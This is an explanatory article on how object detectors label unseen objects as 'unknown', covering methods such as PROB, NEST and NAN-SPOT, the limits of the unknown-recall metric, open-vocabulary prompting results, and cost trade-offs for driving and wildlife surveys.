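The argument for an "unknown" label is that it lets a vehicle's planner account for objects the detector wasn't trained to name. Zhang and colleagues, who added the small objectness estimator to Deformable DETR, point out that training labels omit road debris, fallen cargo and temporary construction materials. A planner that receives no box for these objects underestimates the risk. A missing box does not necessarily cause a collision, because vehicles also have other sensors and fallbacks such as an emergency stop.

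An OOD filter can relabel a rejected box "unknown", but it cannot supply a missing one. Open-world detectors try to do both.

### How open-world detectors learn the label

Unseen objects are unlabelled, so the training data has no examples of "unknown". ORE, the detector of Joseph and colleagues, creates them by taking region proposals that have high objectness but overlap no labelled object, and training on them as if an annotator had marked them "unknown". OW-DETR does the same with regions where the backbone's features are strongly active. These *pseudo-labels* carry over the errors of the score that selected them, so if a piece of fence has high objectness, the detector learns to report fences as unknown objects.

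PROB needs no pseudo-labels. As Tsuchiya, Inoue and Yasui (2025), in *Decoupled PROB*, explain, it fits one Gaussian to the features of all labelled objects, whatever their class, and computes:

objectness = exp(−d²)

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the Gaussian. Objectness is 0.90 for a box with d² = 0.1 and 0.14 for a box with d² = 2. PROB multiplies every class score by the objectness, including the score for "unknown".

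PROB's objectness training pulls the features of all objects together, while its class training pushes different classes apart. To reduce this conflict, Tsuchiya and colleagues stop predicting objectness after the second of six decoder layers. They also change where the queries start. Together, these changes only raised the share of unseen objects found from 19.4% to 20.3%.

### Where 15,704 unseen objects go

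In *NEST*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such low figures mean that the detector draws no box on most unseen objects. They followed 15,704 unseen objects through successive versions of RandBox, a detector that starts from random boxes, which they trained without its usual pseudo-labels. The known classes were the 20 VOC classes, and the unseen objects belonged to the other 60 COCO classes.

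The first version had outputs only for the known classes. It drew at least one box with an IoU of 0.5 or more around 67.3% of the unseen objects, and gave all of those boxes a known label. For example, it labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases. The 67.3% includes boxes at any confidence, some of which a user's threshold would discard, so it is not a rate of hallucinated detections.

The second version added a "not known" output, trained to be high on every box that matched no labelled object, including background boxes. The share of objects with only known labels fell to 0.4%, but the detector found only 0.5% of the unseen objects. Another 61.1% had a box labelled "unknown" that never reached the output, because the detector keeps only 100 boxes per image and background boxes ranked higher. The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unseen objects.

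Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is probably because grass clearly belongs to no known class, while a zebra looks partly like a horse. A high "not known" score is therefore a reason to withhold the label "horse", but not a reason to report an object.

Reversing the ranking, so that boxes rank by one minus their "not known" score, gives a typical unseen object 0.31 and typical background 0.16. This change alone raised the share of unseen objects found to 37.6%. However, it favours unseen objects that resemble known classes, so a scrap of tyre that resembles no known class could still rank with the background. Resemblance matters a good deal for debris on a road, but Zhang and colleagues don't break their results down by it.

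### Ranking by the fit of the box

NEST's own ranking uses a prediction of how well each box fits an object, much like the score in the Object Localization Network. The target for a box is its highest IoU with any labelled object, and the loss is:

ranking loss = average of |predicted fit − IoU|, over boxes with an IoU above 0.3

A box with an IoU of 0.70 and a predicted fit of 0.55 contributes an error of 0.15. A box on an unlabelled zebra doesn't count toward the error, as in the Object Localization Network.

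The limit of 0.3 is a compromise. A low limit counts boxes on unlabelled objects as bad fits, but a high one gives the network no low targets, so it scores background boxes almost as high as objects. Zhang and colleagues chose the value by hiding five of the twenty VOC classes and measuring how many objects from those classes the detector found. It found 60.4% with a limit of 0 and 70.6% with a limit of 0.2.

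Ranking by fit raised the share of objects found, out of 15,704, from 37.6% to 43.5%. Most of the improvement over 0.5% therefore came from no longer favoring background.

Adding a "not known" output lowered mAP on the known classes slightly, from 63.3 to 62.4. In training, 95% to 99% of the boxes have the target "not known", which inflates that output on known objects too. To keep the loss in mAP small, Zhang and colleagues had to subtract a constant from the output's logit, about 1.5 when the share is 95%. Without this correction, mAP in the hidden-class trial was 7.5 points lower.

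### What unknown recall leaves out

On this benchmark, the best earlier detector in the comparison, OrthogonalDet, found 24.6% of the unseen objects. Over nine comparisons on three benchmarks, NEST found between 3.8% and 195% more unseen objects than the best other detector. Part of the gain comes from returning more "unknown" boxes. On R-OWODB, which introduces the COCO classes in random order, NEST found 42.5% of the unseen objects in the first stage, and OrthogonalDet found 14.4%. When both returned 12.1 "unknown" boxes per image, NEST found 20.7%.

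*Unknown recall*, the measure behind these figures, does not penalise false boxes. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector could find almost every unseen object by covering the image with a dense grid of "unknown" boxes. Their counts for the third stage of R-OWODB, with 60 known classes, allow a rough estimate of the false alarms. At 53.1 "unknown" boxes per image, a detector returns about 221,000 boxes on the 4,167 test images. NEST's recall of 37% at that setting implies about 1,940 matches with annotated unseen objects, fewer than one box in a hundred. Some of the other boxes lie on real objects outside COCO's classes, such as a slice of kiwi, and a cut-off on the ranking score would remove many more, but the recall figure alone does not show that the list of boxes is usable.

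In the first stage of the usual benchmark, NEST found four times as many unseen objects as the original RandBox, but it still gave unseen objects 4,376 false labels from known classes, compared with RandBox's 4,498. Both results are possible because an object counts as found if one box on it is labeled "unknown", even if another is labeled "horse". If each error concerns a different object, 28% of the unseen objects still have a false label.

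RandBox's error count comes from its own paper, and Ammar and colleagues counted about ten times as many errors in a similar test, so this comparison is not very reliable. On R-OWODB, where one team trained both detectors, the error count fell from 3,582 to 1,779. An "unknown" output can reduce hallucinated detections, but unknown recall does not measure by how much.

NEST also tries to assign each unseen object to a broader category, such as "animal", which is more informative than "unknown" alone. A vehicle could then anticipate that a zebra may move, unlike a fallen tree. For each category, NEST builds a region in feature space from the known members and widens it to make room for others. It learns how far to widen the region by hiding known classes, such as by treating a giraffe as an animal of no listed class. In the third stage of R-OWODB, it chose the right category for 49.5% of the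 unseen objects it had found, averaged over classes. Counting the objects it missed, the figure was 26.7%.

### NAN-SPOT: an unknown label without retraining the detector

The estimator on Deformable DETR is part of a system called NAN-SPOT, which keeps the known label of any box with a class score above 0.25. It labels a lower-scoring box "unknown" if the estimated objectness is high, and background otherwise.

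Zhang and colleagues tested NAN-SPOT on their newly annotated photographs, with all 80 COCO classes known. Its unknown recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 39.2%, slightly above PROB's 37.6%. Its mAP was 49.3, compared with 49.9 for the best of the four other methods. The largest difference was in false known labels. NAN-SPOT produced 308, while the other methods produced between 881 and 4,131.

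The estimator probably had little effect on the count of 308 false known labels. Zhang and colleagues built it in two forms, a random forest and a small neural network. The two forms found different shares of the unseen objects but produced the same number of false known labels. The count seems to depend on the 0.25 limit, which both forms share. An unseen object with a high "horse" score passes that limit and keeps the label, whatever its objectness.

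Raising the limit finds more unseen objects but lowers mAP, because some known objects are then reported as "unknown". Training the estimator takes about a minute, while the rival methods take 140 GPU-hours or more. However, it starts from an already trained detector and, unlike NEST, needs images in which the unseen objects are labelled.

### Do open-vocabulary detectors avoid the problem?

An open-vocabulary detector has learned from a huge range of images and text, so it may be able to recognize a zebra. But if the prompt lists only "horse" and "cow", the detector can assign only those labels.

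*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested seven detectors on COCO photographs twice, once with all 80 class names and once with only the names of classes absent from the picture, so every box in the second run was an error. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections from the first run, correct detections made up only 5.9% to 21.9% of the total, even with the best confidence measure for each detector. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept between 16% and 49% of the correct detections.

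The researchers set no minimum score, so their raw counts of 20 to 300 errors per image overstate the problem. Two detectors also returned exactly 300 boxes for every image, which suggests a fixed output limit.

These are older detectors, and newer ones may do much better. Görnhardt and colleagues' 2026 filter in effect tests SAM3 on absent classes, because it prompts SAM3 with another detector's wrong labels. At the 95% cut-off, SAM3 confirmed at most 16.5% of these labels in any of the four main tests. With VOC as the known classes and COCO as the source of unseen objects, it confirmed 4% of the wrong labels on large objects and 22% on small ones. The test ignores any box that SAM3 draws elsewhere in the picture. Repeating Miller and colleagues' experiment with SAM3 would fill that gap.

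### What their confidence scores measure

A user needs a threshold to reject the remaining false boxes, but confidence scores also vary with object size. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) prompted Grounding DINO with the names of objects that were present. Average confidence was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones. OWL-ViT and YOLO-World, two other open-vocabulary detectors, showed the same pattern. Finding half of the objects required a threshold of 0.13 for small ones and 0.48 for large ones. A single threshold could therefore discard a distant horse and keep a false "horse" box on a zebra that fills the frame, though Soon and Hsieh didn't test absent classes.

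The prompt's wording also affects confidence. For the same large objects, confidence averaged 0.40 when the prompt named the category, as in "a dog", and 0.19 when the prompt was "an object". Unseen objects are therefore hard to find with a general prompt at the usual confidence threshold.

A detector may also give a high score to an object other than the intended one. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) reports a simulation in which a named grocery item was hidden behind others. The share of scenes in which enough of the item was visible fell from 100% to 12%, while Grounding DINO's average confidence stayed at 0.40. The detector's boxes had moved to neighbouring items of the same category, so the label could still be right.

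A test on real video comes closer to the case where the class is absent. In six clips, each with only one annotated object, Grounding DINO's box landed on that object in 8% of the 99 frames where it was mostly hidden or much smaller than usual. Some of the other boxes may have fit the object loosely, because part of it was often still visible.

### Prompting for anything at all

The simplest way to get an "unknown" label from an open-vocabulary detector is to ask for "object". Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tried several such prompts on 179 real street photographs, each with one annotated hazard, at a threshold of 0.1:

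| Detector and prompt | Hazards found | Other boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 154 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 100 | 2,400 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 22 | 0 |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 133 | 197 |
| YOLO-World, "obstacle on the street" | 9 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 37 | 680 |

Changing the prompt from "object" to "obstacle" reduced the number of objects YOLO-World found from 133 to 9, so an engineer would have to test each wording. Some of the boxes that match no annotation may still be on real objects, since the annotators did not mark everything.

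Describing an object precisely doesn't guarantee that a detector will find it either. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), 16 people wrote prompts for 12 types of unfamiliar object. In 65.1% of attempts, neither Grounding DINO nor Detic, another open-vocabulary detector, found the target.

Adding labels for "something else" to the prompt can absorb false boxes, but it can also reduce correct detections. When Miller and colleagues added 100 random strings to the class list of one detector, OV-DETR, errors fell by 84% and correct detections by 15%. Detic lost 31% of its correct detections after they added only five labels made from random vectors instead of words.

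*CODE*, by Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), instead adds a trained "unknown" score to OWL-ViT. Earlier methods multiplied such a score by one minus the highest known-class probability, so a zebra with a 0.80 probability for "horse" would keep only a fifth of its "unknown" score. CODE adjusts this penalty according to the gap between the top two known classes, so an object that resembles several of them loses less. The adjustment does little for a zebra that resembles only a horse, because the gap is wide. Together with two other changes, it raised average precision on unknown objects by 2.6 points, to 21.7.

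### Which tasks favour which output

The choice comes down to the cost of a missed object, M, and the cost of a false alarm, F. If a box has probability p of holding an unseen object that matters, reporting it is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With YOLO-World and the prompt "object on the street", 133 of 330 boxes (40%) were on hazards, so reporting is better on average if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio rises to about 12 for Grounding DINO with "object", and to more than 100 for NEST at 53.1 "unknown" boxes per image. Unannotated objects make these ratios too high. Discarding low-scoring boxes would lower them but cause more misses.

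It is better to ignore unseen objects when counting known animals, checking stock or searching for a named item, because M is close to zero. But an OOD filter usually discards about 5% of the detections of known classes, and proximal retraining slightly lowers mAP and may lose more known objects at a fixed threshold.

An "unknown" label suits driving because M can be enormous. In NEST, the label lowered mAP by 0.9 points, but false alarms are the larger problem. Even with its better prompt, YOLO-World produced about one unmatched box per photograph, and a car that braked for every such box would be braking almost constantly. A planner would have to respond only to boxes that are in the vehicle's path and persist over several frames.

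The "unknown" label also suits some wildlife surveys. Biologists who want to find species missing from their list can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the picture for a few seconds.
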